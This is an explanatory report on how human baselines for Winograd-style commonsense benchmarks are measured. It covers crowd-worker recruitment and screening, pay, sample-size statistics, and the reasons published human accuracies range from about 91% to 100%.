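# Human scores on commonsense tests: how they are measured, how crowd workers are checked, and why published figures differ

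## What a human score on a commonsense test is for

Commonsense tests for AI cover things that nearly everyone knows but few people write down, such as that a big object won't fit in a small case, or that the person who got help is the one who says thank you. The developers of such a test usually publish the scores of some AI systems alongside the accuracy of people on the same questions, which is called the human baseline. Claims that a machine is below, at or above human level depend on this baseline. For a group of closely related tests, the published baselines range from about 91% to 100%.

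A commonsense test is a benchmark, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a community of researchers typically picks as a shared way to compare AI models. The metric for the tests here is accuracy, the share of questions on which an answer matches the answer key, which lists the answers the test's makers count as correct. An accuracy means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would earn on average, which is 50% when each question has two choices. The human baseline comes mostly from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

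### The trophy and the suitcase

Most of the tests descend from the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern expanded the proposal in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* a year later. They objected that the Turing test rewards deception and evasive small talk, and they wanted short questions with clear answers instead. For example, the reader is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say which of the two things is too big.

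In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The two versions together make a Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis had a pair about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit. In one version the reason is that "they" feared violence, and in the other that "they" advocated it.

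Every schema has a sentence and a question about which party a pronoun refers to. The sentence mentions two parties of the same sort (two men, two women, two objects, or two groups), and the pronoun could grammatically refer to either. Replacing one word, called the special word, with its alternate changes the answer.

The pairing ensures that any rule that ignores the special word does no better, on average, than guessing. A test uses only one half of each schema, picked at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun, for example, will be right on one half of the pair and wrong on the other, so its expected accuracy is 50%.

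A program can still exploit the special word itself, and two further rules deal with this. Levesque and his co-authors reject a schema in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic (linguists call such limits selectional restrictions), so a program can answer without the rest of the sentence. They also reject a schema in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" appear together in any large body of text. The schema is acceptable if a delivery truck replaces the racecar. In general, a schema must be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test over a large collection of text will reliably find the answer.

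The most important rule for human scores is that the answer must be obvious to a human reader. Levesque and colleagues suggest imagining the reader's Aunt Edna, who has no training but should answer at once, ideally without noticing that the sentence was ambiguous. They give an example that narrowly fails. If Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner, then Bill won, but if Frank was pleased, either man might have won, because people are sometimes glad for their friends. The sentence becomes usable only when Bill is a longtime rival and Frank feels either vindicated or crushed.

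What counts as obvious also depends on the reader. In another of their schemas, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel or, in the other version, styrofoam. They concede that this could trouble someone who has barely heard of styrofoam, so they expected that somebody would have to try the questions on people before using them in a test.

Three of the people behind the challenge reviewed it ten years later with two others. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) write that the rules proved much harder to check than anyone had assumed. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether readers notice the ambiguity. Researchers measure accuracy instead, which is a weaker check because a person who reads the sentence three times and works out the answer scores the same as one who saw no difficulty.

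### The related question sets

Good schemas are slow to write. Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour. Other researchers have since built related sets that are larger or use a different format, and six sets are relevant to this report.

- WSC is the original collection, which AI experts wrote by hand; it now has 285 sentences, but most papers report results on the first 273.
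- PDPs, or pronoun disambiguation problems, come from novels, newspapers and magazines, sometimes with edits, and look like half a schema with no twin.
- DPR, the Definite Pronoun Resolution dataset, consists of 1,886 schema-style problems by 30 undergraduates, who worked under looser rules, so that word association gives away more of the answers.
- WNLI belongs to GLUE, a set of nine language tests, and asks whether a second sentence, with the pronoun already replaced by a name or noun, follows from the first.
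- SuperGLUE-WSC belongs to GLUE's harder successor and asks, true or false, whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun.
- WinoGrande, by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, has about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank problems from Mechanical Turk workers, and a core of 12,282 that survived an algorithm for removing questions with statistical giveaways.

The score a program can get without understanding the questions depends on how many answers each question offers and how often each answer is correct. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) covers 108 pronoun disambiguation problems (PDPs), 34 of which offered three to five possible answers. Guessing would get 47.6 of the 108 right on average, or 44%. On SuperGLUE-WSC, one of the two answers is more common, and a program that always gives it scores 65.1%. A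 score of 65% is therefore 21 points better than guessing on those PDPs, but no better than always giving the more common answer on SuperGLUE-WSC.

### Showing that the questions are easy

A high human score is evidence that the questions pass the Aunt Edna rule, which requires that ordinary people be able to answer them. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, who organised the first Winograd contest, justify the rule in their contest plan, *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They point out that the aim is to find out whether systems are as intelligent as humans, "not more intelligent". If people fail a question, a machine's failure on it is little evidence that the machine has less common sense than they do.

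Testing questions on people reveals bad ones. When Davis and colleagues put both halves of 89 new schemas to nine people each, most people did not give the intended answer on three of the halves. The organisers called these questions very badly designed and thought it unreasonable to say that the people were wrong. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, used human scores to choose whole tasks. They tested people and a language model on each remaining candidate and dropped tasks that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for the model.

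It is less clear how high the human score needs to be. Levesque and his co-authors expected people to score close to 100% on properly made schemas. Sakaguchi and colleagues call their problems trivial for humans, who score 94%. On a test set of 1,767 questions, that means people's answers differ from the answer key on about a hundred.

A human score can only show whether a test is easy for people, not whether a program could pass it without common sense. Kocijan and his co-authors report that Trichelair and colleagues had earlier found 37 of the 273 WSC sentences (13.6%) that can be solved with simple word patterns. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can pick the roof simply because roofs are the sort of thing people repair. People probably find that sentence as easy as any other, so their accuracy wouldn't reveal the flaw.

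### Setting a pass mark

Levesque's challenge was meant to be a test that a machine could pass or fail, with the human score setting the pass mark. At first that score was only expected to be "close to 100%", but a contest with prize money needed a specific number. Under the plan of Morgenstern and colleagues, a system had to reach 90% or come within three percentage points of the agreement among human testers, whichever was higher. If people agreed 95% of the time, the system needed 92%. The organisers then tested people, who scored about 91% overall, and concluded that 90% was a conservative pass mark for "near human" ability.

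The contest took place in 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, the organisers' report by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, gives the final terms. The first round used PDPs and the second used schema halves, and the prize was $25,000 for a system that scored at least 90% on both and no more than 5% below people. Four teams entered six systems. Scores on the 60 PDPs of the first round ranged from 32% to 58%, and two systems by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China got the top score. They reached it only after a repair, because unexpected punctuation in the input files had caused problems for Liu's programs. In the original run no system scored above 48%, which is hardly above the chance level for problems of this type.

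The second round never took place, and nobody won a prize. Even the smaller prizes of $1,000, $750 and $500 required a score of more than 65%, according to the rules on Commonsense Reasoning, the contest's website.

When the best machine scored 58%, it made no difference whether people scored 91% or 100%, but three years later the exact human score mattered. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model called RoBERTa on WinoGrande, and it scored 90.1% on WSC. Their table also lists two human scores for WSC, 92.1% from an earlier study and 96.5% from their own crowd workers. The 2016 terms for schemas required a machine to score at least 90% and come within five points of people. RoBERTa would meet those terms if compared with the first human score, which is 2.0 points higher than its own, but not the second, which is 6.4 points higher.

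### Measuring headroom

Third, developers use a human baseline to judge whether a benchmark still has room for progress. This headroom is the human baseline minus the best machine score. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured people on GLUE for this purpose. People averaged 87.1 across the nine tasks, and the best system in late May 2019 scored 83.9, which left 3.2 points of headroom. By early July the best system scored 88.4, which left none.

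WNLI was the exception in that study, with people more than 30 points ahead. Wang and colleagues kept a version of the task when they built SuperGLUE, expecting the remaining gap to be hard to close. Their human average over the eight new tasks was 89.8, against 71.5 for their best baseline system. The gap was widest on SuperGLUE-WSC, where people scored 100% and machines did no better than the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a Microsoft model called DeBERTa had since reached an average of 90.3 on SuperGLUE, half a point above the human average.

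Headroom is the human score minus the model's score, so any error in the human score changes it by the same amount. A four-point error makes no practical difference when the gap is 35 points, but when the gap is 3.2 points, it can determine whether there is a gap at all. Human baselines therefore need the most care late in a benchmark's life, but developers usually measure them once, near the start.

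Machines passed 90% on WSC in 2019, and Kocijan and colleagues regard the original challenge as largely overcome, but human scores are still needed. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) objects that a surprising number of evaluations claim to measure human-like performance without any human data. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a baseline from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The human scores on Winograd tests come from less formal samples, mostly crowd workers and, in one case, people recruited through a university computer science department.

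### The published scores

The earliest score in the table, the 92.1% that later papers quote, comes from David Bender's 2015 study, *Establishing a Human Baseline for the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

| Human accuracy | Source | Year | Question set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92.1% | Bender | 2015 | WSC |
| 90.9% | Davis and colleagues | 2016 | 108 PDPs |
| 92% and 93% | Davis and colleagues | 2016 | Two sets of 89 schema halves |
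| 95.9% | Nangia and Bowman | 2019 | WNLI |
| 96.5% | Sakaguchi and colleagues | 2019 | WSC |
| 94.0% | Sakaguchi and colleagues | 2019 | WinoGrande |
| 100% | Wang and colleagues | 2019 | SuperGLUE-WSC |

Kocijan and colleagues trace another human score for WSC, 86.5%, to a footnote in a 2018 paper by Rudinger and colleagues. The footnote gives no method, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Some of the spread must come from the questions, since a PDP from a Victorian novel differs from a sentence about a suitcase. But Bender and the WinoGrande team both drew on WSC, and their results are 4.4 points apart. Kocijan and colleagues even treat WNLI and SuperGLUE-WSC as a single dataset because they consist of the same examples, yet the human scores are 95.9% and 100%. Since the questions in these comparisons are the same or nearly so, something else must also affect the human score.

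## Choosing the people and the testing conditions

Bender's 92.1% on WSC came from hundreds of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who each spent about ten minutes answering questions. The 90.9% on PDPs came from 19 people in and around one university department, who took a printed test. The two results are only 1.2 points apart, but individual scores on the PDPs ranged from 76% to 100%.

### Bender's crowd workers

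According to Davis and colleagues, Bender had 403 workers answer 40 questions each, taking an average of 15 seconds per question. Isaak (2021), in *A Fully-Fledged Approach to the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describes the study more fully and puts the number of workers at 407. The questions covered the WSC collection, which then had 143 schemas, or 286 halves, so each half got about 56 of the roughly 16,000 answers. Bender also wrote 18 schemas for the collection, according to the online list *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*.

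Bender's workers learned after each answer whether it was right, and they could see their updated score. This may have raised the result, because a running score gives people a reason to concentrate and feedback teaches them what kind of answer the test's makers have in mind.

Isaak's own test from 2020 gave feedback only in a short training round. On the crowd platform MicroWorkers, 306 adults from English-speaking countries answered 943 schema halves from DPR, with at least 30 people per half. They scored 91% and took 17.9 seconds per question. Isaak concludes that 91–92% could serve as the baseline for adults. The result suggests that Bender's feedback didn't raise scores by many points, although the questions were different and Isaak left out eight people who did badly on check questions.

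The WinoGrande team also tested people on DPR and got 95.2%, 4.2 points above Isaak's result. The gap between the team's and Bender's results on WSC is nearly the same size, so both gaps probably come from how the team ran its tests rather than from the questions.

The English proficiency of Bender's workers is less clear. Isaak and Michael (2018), in *A Data-Driven Metric of Hardness for WSC Sentences*, describe them as US residents who speak English fluently and, in the next sentence, as native speakers. Many fluent US residents are not native speakers, and the New York results below suggest that the difference could matter.

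Vocabulary and general knowledge also mattered. Bender reported that some people were unfamiliar with concepts in the sentences and that scores correlated with familiarity, much as Levesque and his co-authors had feared with styrofoam. One example that Levesque's group had repaired was fairly hard. In it, Frank feels vindicated because his longtime rival Bill reveals that he won. The winner should be Frank, but only 73% of Bender's workers chose him. Only 45% chose the intended answer in a sentence about a pot that won't go on a shelf because "it" is too tall. That answer is the pot, but most people chose the shelf, presumably because they took "tall" to mean "high".

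### Twenty-one people in New York

Davis and colleagues recruited participants through two email lists of New York University's computer science department. They asked for fluent English speakers who were not linguistics experts. Of the 21 people who took part, 17 were current students of the department, three were alumni and one was a high school student. Seven were native speakers. Everyone was offered money for about an hour's work, but the alumni declined.

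There were three printed tests. One had the 108 PDPs, and the other two each had one half of each of the 89 schemas, with the halves assigned at random. Nobody got both halves of a schema, because seeing one might affect how a person reads the other. People started with one test, and those who finished it in about half an hour could go on to another. 19 people did the PDPs, and nine did each set of schema halves.

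Each question had a short text with the pronoun in bold, followed by the phrase around the pronoun and the possible answers in the order they appeared in the text. People wrote the letter of the most plausible answer, or an "X" if they thought the question was genuinely ambiguous. They could also ask what an unfamiliar word meant, and three people asked about a total of four words. Bender's workers had no one to ask about words like "vindicated", though they could look them up.

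The organisers had also changed the proper names in the PDPs, so that nobody would recognise the novel a passage came from. Two readers still recognised a prominent person whose name had been changed.

Davis and colleagues acknowledge that this shows little in general. The group was small, represented no particular population and had mixed levels of English. Its members were presumably bright and good at taking tests, which would raise the score, but two thirds were not native speakers, which would probably lower it. The task also differed from ordinary reading, where people normally have more context and more distractions, and can often follow a story without working out every pronoun. The organisers claimed only that the results supported the contest's 90% bar, and noted that this fitted with Bender's 92%.

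That bar is not low for an individual person. Seven of the 19 people scored below 90% on the PDPs, and all seven were non-native speakers. (For the contest itself, the organisers picked 60 PDPs on which people had mostly agreed.)

### Native speakers and others

The seven native speakers averaged 95% on the PDPs and the 12 others averaged 88%. Davis and colleagues thought the difference was probably not statistically significant with so few people, but they published every individual score. Applying Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups, to those scores gives a p-value of about 0.015. If the two groups were equally good, a gap this large would turn up about once or twice in a hundred such studies. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 12.7 points.

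Three people, all non-native speakers, scored much lower than the rest, at 76%, 77% and 80%. Leaving them out raises the non-native average to 92% and the overall average to 93%, while the native average stays at 95%. The gap between native and non-native speakers therefore shrinks from about seven points to between three and four, although the organisers write that it vanishes. A gap of that size could easily be chance in a group of 16. But removing the lowest scorers from only the lower-scoring group will always narrow the gap, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that language makes no difference.

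The schema results are a better reason to doubt that these three people simply had poor English. The two who scored 76% and 77% on the PDPs scored 92% and 91% on their schema halves, where the average was 93%. The third scored 80% on the PDPs and 87% on the schemas. PDPs come from literary prose and some offer up to five answers, so they may be harder for a non-native reader than a schema sentence about a suitcase. The three may also have been tired or rushed on one test.

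The mix of people therefore affects the baseline. With these scores, the same PDP questions and answer key would have given a human baseline of about 95% if only native speakers had been tested, and 88% if only non-native speakers had been.

### Teenagers at break time

The lowest human score on WSC sentences comes from a school in Cyprus. In December 2017, Isaak and Michael gave the first 100 sentences of the collection to 126 students aged 11 to 15. Each student answered a quarter of them in the computer lab, which took about ten minutes of a break between lessons. The reward was a chocolate bar worth €0.50. Most students were not native speakers, though all rated their English as at least good. They averaged 60.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The adults Bender tested had scored 91% on the same 100 sentences.

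The nine students who were native English speakers did even worse, at 54.8%. Isaak and Michael take this to suggest that age, not language, explains the low scores, since older people have had more time to pick up less common knowledge. This is weak evidence, because nine students gave only about 225 answers, and chance alone could move their average by six or seven points in either direction.

The scores on single sentences, which Isaak reports in the dissertation, also raise doubts about both explanations.

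| Sentence | Bender's adults | Cypriot teenagers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset. | 100% | 53% |
| Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't successful. | 98% | 43% |
| The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. | 92% | 50% |
| The lawyer asked the witness a question, but he was reluctant to repeat it. | 63% | 32% |
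| I couldn't put the pot on the shelf because it was too tall. | 45% | 37% |

Vocabulary was clearly a problem in places. One student didn't know the word "councilmen", and another said they didn't understand "reluctant". But the sentence about Jim and Kevin has no rare words, and a 13-year-old surely knows that people yell when they are upset. A likely explanation for the 53% is that many students weren't trying very hard, which would not be surprising during a school break. They were not all guessing, though, since sentences that were harder for the adults tended to be harder for the students too, with a correlation of 0.43.

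Age, language, motivation and setting all differed between the two studies, so the 30-point gap can't be attributed to any one of them. But it does show how low human scores on these sentences can go when testing conditions are poor.

### French and German schemas

Researchers can use translated schemas to test native speakers of other languages. Amsili and Seminck (2017), in *Schémas Winograd en français*, adapted the English collection to French and tested 203 halves online on 22 people, each of whom saw only one half of any given schema. They scored 93.6%, slightly above Bender's result.

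Direct translation often failed. In one English schema, a drain is clogged with hair, and "it" has to be cleaned or removed. Because the usual French word for hair is plural, the pronoun would reveal the answer, so the translators replaced the hair with soap. They also dropped items they could not agree on. This care may help explain why the French version was no harder than the original.

German speakers did much worse in *A German WSC dataset comparing coreference resolution by humans and machines* (Petersen and Spalek, 2025). Petersen and Spalek paid 100 native speakers €2.50 each through the crowd platform Clickworker. Half of the 100 test sentences were translations from WSC, and half came from Wino-X, a translated offshoot of WinoGrande. Individual accuracy was 73% overall, 85% on the WSC sentences and 61% on the Wino-X sentences. Question quality probably accounts for most of that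 difference. Petersen and Spalek describe the Wino-X items as crowd-generated and machine-translated, while they had revised their own translations by hand.

Even the 85% is about seven points below Bender's score. One reason may be that people didn't know what kind of test they were taking. Each person saw only ten Winograd sentences, mixed with 15 filler sentences that disguised the pattern. Bender's workers had 40 in a row with feedback, so they almost certainly noticed that every sentence contained a small puzzle. The German participants also filled a gap with one of three pronouns, *er*, *sie* or *es* (he, she or it), so a guess would be right a third of the time instead of half.

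Because of the extra pronoun, people often wrongly chose *es* to refer to the whole situation the sentence described instead of one of the two nouns. Without the items on which most people made this error, individual accuracy rises from 73% to 80%. Removing any hard questions would produce part of that increase, but Petersen and Spalek regard many of the *es* answers as a reasonable reinterpretation of the sentence rather than a failure to understand it.

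### Letting people answer "ambiguous"

The New York tests allowed the answer "X" because the organisers wanted to find badly made questions, and a clear statement that a question is ambiguous is more useful for this than a guess. But the option puts people at a disadvantage when their accuracy is measured. An "X" never matches the intended answer, while a machine that is just as unsure has to guess and will sometimes be right.

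Someone who answers 100 two-choice questions, getting 90 right and four wrong and marking six as ambiguous, scores 90%. If they had to guess on those six, they would get about three right and score about 93%. In general, the forced-choice score is *s* + *gx*, where *s* is the share of answers that match the key, *x* is the share marked as ambiguous, and *g* is the chance that a guess is right.

Davis and colleagues don't report how often people answered "X", but the formula gives a range for the forced-choice score. On the PDPs, 9.1% of answers failed to match the key. The forced-choice score is the published 90.9% if none of these was an "X", and about 94.9% (90.9 + 0.44 × 9.1) if all of them were and people would otherwise have guessed with the average 44% chance of success. The real figure is probably nearer the bottom of this range, since some of the mismatches must have been ordinary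 mistakes. The organisers also suspected that people might have avoided "X", perhaps without noticing, because they sensed it was unwelcome.

A difference of a point or two would still matter in a contest that required machines to score within a few points of people. For a fair comparison, people and machines should have the same options, and people who are unsure should also have to choose an answer.

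### Time per question

People in these studies took longer than the Aunt Edna rule suggests. Someone who did two of the New York tests in an hour answered 197 questions, averaging 18.3 seconds per question, including reading. That is close to the 15 seconds in Bender's study and the 17.9 in Isaak's. Davis and colleagues set no limit for single questions and didn't time people individually, but most took between 45 and 75 minutes. One person finished two tests in 25 minutes, or 7.6 seconds per question.

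The hour still affected who took which test. The organisers offered a second test only to people who had finished the first fairly quickly, so 16 of the 18 people who did the schemas were among the faster workers. Three of the five who completed only one test were native speakers, which the organisers found curious.

Slower responses aren't more accurate. In the German study, accuracy was 71% for the fastest tenth of the responses and 65% for the slowest tenth. The likely reason is that people slow down when a sentence is hard, so the result is weak evidence of how hurrying them would affect their accuracy. Researchers would have to test that by giving similar people the same questions with different deadlines.

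Researchers can also use response times to exclude answers. Amsili and Seminck excluded those that took less than one second or more than 60. Nobody can read a sentence and a question in under a second, so the lower limit removes careless clicks. The upper limit is more debatable, because it removes answers from people who left the task but may also remove some from people who were struggling with a hard question, and those should count toward human accuracy.

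### What 19 people can establish

A small group gives an imprecise average, even under perfect testing conditions. The 19 scores on the PDPs have a standard deviation of 7.6 points, which is roughly how far a typical person was from the average. Dividing this by the square root of the number of people gives a standard error of 7.6/√19, or 1.7 points, which is how much the average itself would typically vary from one such group to another. For a group of 19, a 95% interval extends 2.1 standard errors in each direction, or about 3.7 points.

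The human score on these PDPs is therefore somewhere between about 87% and 95%. Both Bender's 92.1% and the contest's 90% threshold lie inside that range. But the agreement between the two early studies is weaker support than it seems, because the New York data would fit a true score of 88% or 94% just as well.

The schema halves had only nine people per set. One set averaged 92%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, which gives a margin of about 4.6 points either way. Another averaged 93%, with a standard deviation of 3 points and a margin of 2.3. The one-point difference between them is smaller than either margin, so it isn't meaningful. Halving either margin would take about four times as many people.

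Bender's study, with 403 people, is much stronger in this respect. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error would be about one point. Bender's sample size therefore can't explain the gap between that study's figure and the WinoGrande team's.

These margins account only for chance differences in who took part, and they assume that the participants are a random sample of the population being studied. They don't account for a recruiting method that favours one kind of person. If Davis and colleagues had recruited 400 people through the same email lists, they would have had a very precise figure, but only for that department. Their seven native speakers averaged 95.3%, just above the top of the interval for the whole group.

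## Training and screening crowd workers

The New York organisers required little more than fluent English. Researchers who hire crowd workers usually screen them more strictly, because a few careless workers can lower the average substantially. If nine in ten workers answer 95% of two-choice questions correctly and the tenth guesses, the average falls to 90.5%. That 4.5-point drop is about the same as the gap between Bender's result on WSC and the WinoGrande team's.

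### Approval rates and location

The easiest filters use records that the platform already keeps. Whoever posts a task can approve or reject each submission, and a worker's approval rate is the share of their submissions that were approved. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) compares how researchers obtained the human scores for several language tests. The developers of ReCoRD, a reading task that later became part of SuperGLUE, hired 2,257 Mechanical Turk workers. Each had to live in the US, Canada or the UK and have completed at least 50 tasks, with an approval rate of 95%.

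A high approval rate is weak evidence of good work, because researchers approve almost every submission. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found an approval rate of 99.7% for ordinary submissions on Prolific. A worker's approval rate would therefore drop below 95% only if their work were unusually bad or they were unlucky.

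The same filters can also let in very different people on different platforms. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, requiring US residence and an approval rate above 98% on both. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may mean that some of the Mechanical Turk participants were working together.

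### Practice questions in GLUE and SuperGLUE

With practice questions, researchers can look at the work itself before they admit anyone. The human baselines for GLUE and SuperGLUE both came from this kind of procedure, but the rules for getting in were different. The table shows the steps for the Winograd task in each benchmark and for COPA, a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects. (A COPA question might ask why a girl received a trophy, and offer the answers that she won a spelling bee or made a new friend.)

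| Step | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Hybrid | Mechanical Turk |
| Practice questions | 20 | 5 to 30 |
| Score needed to continue | 65% | The median practice score |
| Average hourly pay in practice | $7.60 | $23.75 |
| Average hourly pay in the main task | $17 | $23.75 |
| Workers per question | 5 | 5 |
| Questions scored | 145 (WNLI) | 146 (SuperGLUE-WSC), 100 (COPA) |
| Human accuracy | 95.9% | 100% on both |

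Nangia and Bowman gave the GLUE workers short instructions, then practice questions in pages of five. Workers checked their own answers against a key, which they could reveal with a button at the bottom of each page. The 65% threshold was "meant only to encourage a reasonable effort" and could do little more, because the platform couldn't stop workers from changing their answers after seeing the key.

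Even for people who don't cheat, 13 correct answers out of 20 is a low threshold. About 13% of people who guess on two-choice questions would reach it, and someone whose true accuracy is 90% would miss it about four times in 10,000. The threshold therefore probably had little effect on the WNLI score. The feedback during practice may have had more, as in Bender's study.

In the main task, five workers answered each question and the most common answer counted. The WNLI test set had 147 questions, but two were lost through a mistake in preparing the data. An accuracy of 95.9% on the other 145 means six errors. With so few questions, the true figure could be between about 91% and 98%.

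Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative because people had only brief instructions and 20 examples to learn each task from. This is a good argument for tasks whose answer keys follow their own conventions. One GLUE task, for example, asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and questions about "the meaning of life" and "the meaning of my life" are labelled a match. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write instructions that fitted such labels. Machines trained on 364,000 labelled pairs beat people by more than 12 points on one of the task's two measures. The argument is much weaker for WNLI, which tests whether people can work out what a pronoun refers to. English speakers do this every day, and 20 more examples would probably not have made them much better at it.

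Wang and colleagues modelled the SuperGLUE procedure on this one but made it much harder to qualify. Workers did between five and 30 practice questions and could press a button to check each answer. Only those who scored at or above the median for all workers in practice could go on. The instructions for the Winograd task included two solved examples, one of which was the styrofoam schema that had worried Levesque and co-authors.

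Wang and colleagues then collected answers to all 146 questions in the SuperGLUE-WSC test set. The majority answers of five workers contained no errors on either SuperGLUE-WSC or COPA. Declerck and colleagues say 100 questions were used for every task, which is correct for COPA but not for SuperGLUE-WSC.

Only four of the eight human scores in SuperGLUE's average of 89.8 come from this procedure. Wang and colleagues took the other four from earlier papers, including the ReCoRD score and one that Nangia and Bowman had measured for GLUE. The average therefore combines scores from people who had to reach the median on a practice test, people who had to reach only 65%, and people who took no practice test.

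### What a cut at the median measures

The two Winograd tasks have nearly the same questions, yet one group of workers made six errors and the other made none. If the groups were equally good, all six errors would fall in the same group only about once in 32 tries. The gap is probably not just luck, though the evidence isn't strong. Screening is an obvious possible cause, but the platform, the pay and the wording of the questions also differed.

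A median cut can raise the human score by different amounts for the same workers and questions, depending on the length of the practice test. Suppose half the workers are careful and answer 97% of questions correctly, while the other half are careless and answer 85% correctly, so the average without screening is 91%. If everyone does 30 practice questions, the median worker makes two mistakes. The cut then admits most of the careful workers and excludes most of the careless ones, and the admitted group averages 95.3%. If everyone does only five practice questions, the median is a perfect score, which many careless workers also reach, and the admitted group averages 92.9%.

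These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. The 91% is the relevant figure for a study of how people in general perform. A study with a median cut measures how well the better-performing workers do after some practice. That is useful for showing that attentive people can find the answers, but it describes a typical person poorly. The median also depends on who signs up that week, while a fixed pass mark such as 65% at least sets the same standard each time.

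Screening workers doesn't produce high human scores on every task. Wang and colleagues also tried a paraphrase test called PAWS but left it out of SuperGLUE. People scored 84% on it, and the language model BERT scored 91.9%. A human score of 100% therefore requires easy questions as well as screening.

### No errors in 100 questions

A perfect score on a sample doesn't mean that the true error rate is zero. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of getting *n* independent questions right in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

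*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a group answers all 100 COPA questions correctly, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is 1 minus the hundredth root of 0.05, or about 3%. For a perfect score on the 146 Winograd questions, the limit is about 2%. A group with a true accuracy of 98% would get all 100 COPA questions right about 13% of the time.

The 2% limit applies to new questions of the same kind, because Wang and colleagues used every question in the test set. Both limits are for the combined answer of five workers, and single workers probably made more mistakes.

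### Attention checks and removals afterwards

Some studies put attention checks inside the test. *GAIN* (2026) reports a human baseline for 1,200 workplace decisions, each given to seven crowd workers. The researchers hid dummy scenarios among the real ones, and each dummy told the worker which option to pick. These items test whether workers are reading rather than how good their judgement is, so removing workers who fail them doesn't directly select for high scores.

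For the human baseline in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025), the researchers gave workers control tasks with known answers, and wrong answers lowered a worker's skill score. Afterwards they dropped workers who kept making errors and disagreeing with the majority. They also calculated the human score from control tasks. Some of the dropped workers were surely careless, but others may have been honest workers who found the questions hard, and their mistakes are part of human performance.

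Removing low scorers after a test raises the average score even when everyone is equally good. If each person in a group has a true accuracy of 90% and answers 20 questions, luck alone will spread out their scores, and the better half will average about 95%. A study that keeps only that half and reports their scores on the same 20 questions will overstate accuracy by about five points. Wang and colleagues avoided this error by choosing people based on practice questions and scoring them on new ones.

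### Pay

Pay varied even more than the thresholds did. Workers on SuperGLUE earned an estimated $23.75 an hour, while those on ReCoRD earned $3.60. Workers on SQuAD, another reading test, got $9 an hour for the first version and $10.50 for the second. Kauffman, who had relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that the work was typically underpaid, although a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines.

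Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay is one reason why people did worse than machines on ReCoRD. This is plausible, since someone earning $3.60 an hour has a reason to hurry. But none of these studies paid people different rates for the same questions, and ReCoRD is also a harder task than a Winograd schema. In Xu and Malkin's study, the answers from Mechanical Turk were far worse than those from the other platform, even though both offered $15 an hour.

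Higher pay may also have a drawback, since Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were somewhat more likely to use ChatGPT on better-paid tasks.

### Workers who ask a language model

The human scores in this report's first table date from 2015 to 2019, before crowd workers had chatbots that could answer the questions for them. Anyone who measures a new baseline has to consider that workers might use one.

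In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Asking workers not to use one, or making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

In October 2026, Sehgal and colleagues published the most direct measurement so far of how often crowd workers use ChatGPT for their answers. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, and matched them by time with 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, and the share didn't rise between December 2022 and February 2026. But 68% of the workers had used it for an answer at least once, and the 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the submissions involving ChatGPT. The 1%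 could be too low, because most of these workers also used other chatbots. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

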